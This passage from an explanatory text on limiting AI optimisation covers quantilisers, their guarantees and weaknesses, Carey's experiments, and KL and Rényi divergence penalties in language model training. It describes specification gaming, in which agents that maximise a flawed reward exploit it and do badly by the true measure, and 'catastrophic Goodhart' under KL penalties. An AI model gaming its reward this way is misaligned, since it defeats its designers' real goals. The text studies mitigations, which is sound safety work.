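This kind of robustness does not cover an optimiser either. Felekis and colleagues take the worst case over environments but average the error over interventions, whereas an optimiser may always choose the intervention with the largest error. Treating the optimiser as a change in conditions would make the guarantee empty. Moving every prediction from an even spread between 0 and 20 °C to 0.1 °C is an average shift of about 10 degrees, and a shift that large could also freeze every house. Taking the worst case over actions as well would cover the optimiser, but the bound would then be the full Kα + J, or 101 units, if any available action came close to the cliff.

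### Optimising less

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantiliser, which picks at random from the best fraction q of some base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person would take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on where utility drops sharply.

Quantilisation works because a q-quantiliser chooses no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does (Carey 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*). So if ordinary behaviour crosses a cliff in utility with probability p, the quantiliser crosses it with probability at most p/q. The same reasoning limits any harm that the goal leaves out. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected harm from a 0.1-quantiliser is at most 10 times that from the base distribution, and that from a 0.01-quantiliser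 is at most 100 times as large.

In the heated house example, suppose the owner's usual settings give predictions spread evenly between 0 and 20 °C, and the error is again equally likely to take any value from −0.5 to 0.5 °C. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 then picks a setting with a prediction between 0 and 2 °C, with each value in that range equally likely.

| Fraction q | Average heating cost | Chance of burst pipes | Expected utility |
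|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (usual settings) | 20 | 0.6% | −20.6 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.3% | −11.3 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 3.1% | −7.1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 6.3% | −8.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 40% | −40.2 |

Moderate optimisation does best, and strong optimisation is worse than none. Marklund and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information designers provide about their preferences, pursuing some goal with some limited amount of optimisation does better than acting without any information. The theorem doesn't specify that amount. An owner who knew about the cliff wouldn't need a quantiliser, since a margin of half a degree would give her a utility of about −1.

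When a cliff is unidentified, a quantiliser limits the risk of going over it only relative to the base distribution. If ordinary behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a 0.01-quantiliser has at most a one-in-10,000 chance, which may still be too high. The guarantee weakens when the agent quantilises repeatedly. If it takes ten steps and quantilises each one separately with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of steps can be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. MIRI's summary lists repeated games among the situations that ordinary quantilisers handle badly.

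Limiting the chance of crossing a cliff doesn't guarantee good results, because ordinary behaviour may also bring benefits that the goal leaves out. Suppose a caretaker's routine has a hidden cost of 1 unit on 99 days out of 100, but on the remaining day he happens to notice a fault during an inspection and saves 99 units. The hidden effects average zero. A quantiliser that drops the inspection because it seems useless would lose 1 unit every day. Carey shows that if hidden benefits and hidden costs are both unbounded, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee.

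Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. In all three, an agent that maximised the flawed reward exploited it and did badly by the true measure, while the quantilisers did better. But quantilisers were clearly better than imitating people only at hopping, and only with q = 0.01. In the other two tasks they were somewhat worse than imitation. The experiments support quantilisation as a way to avoid the worst results of optimisation, but give little evidence that it improves on ordinary human behaviour.

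Developers of language models more often limit optimisation by penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original. This divergence averages the logarithm of how much likelier each output has become, so it can stay small even when a very rare output becomes enormously more likely. Suppose an output has a probability of 10⁻¹² in the original model and training raises it to 1%. The divergence is only about 0.22, although the output is now ten billion times as likely. A 0.1-quantiliser could raise its probability to no more than 10⁻¹¹.

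*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes how this can lead to "catastrophic Goodhart", in which the proxy reward grows without limit even though the divergence stays small. This can happen when extremely high proxy rewards are not rare enough. The paper proves that a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large increases in probability, prevents this growth for a broad class of rewards. Such a penalty also limits the chance of crossing an unidentified cliff, though less strictly than a quantiliser does. If the chi-squared divergence, which corresponds to a Rényi divergence of order 2, is at most 10, the probability of the same action can't rise above about 3 in a million.

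All these limits restrict good actions as much as bad ones. If people would try a line of research only once in a billion attempts, a 0.01-quantiliser that imitates them will try it at most once in ten million, even if it would lead to a cure for cancer. Marklund and colleagues think much of the promise of highly capable AI is its potential to do what people don't know how to do, so they regard reducing the risk without losing that potential as an open problem.
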